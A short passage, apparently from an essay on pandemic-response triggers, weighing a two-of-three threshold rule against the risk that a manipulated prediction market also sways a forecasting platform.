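The pandemic bonds had this weakness, because they paid nobody until the outbreak had met every condition. A regulator could instead act when any two of the three sources cross their thresholds, so that one slow panel can't hold up the response. But two sources give less protection if one copies the other. Forecasters on a platform can see the market price, so someone who manipulates the market for long enough may move the platform's forecast too.
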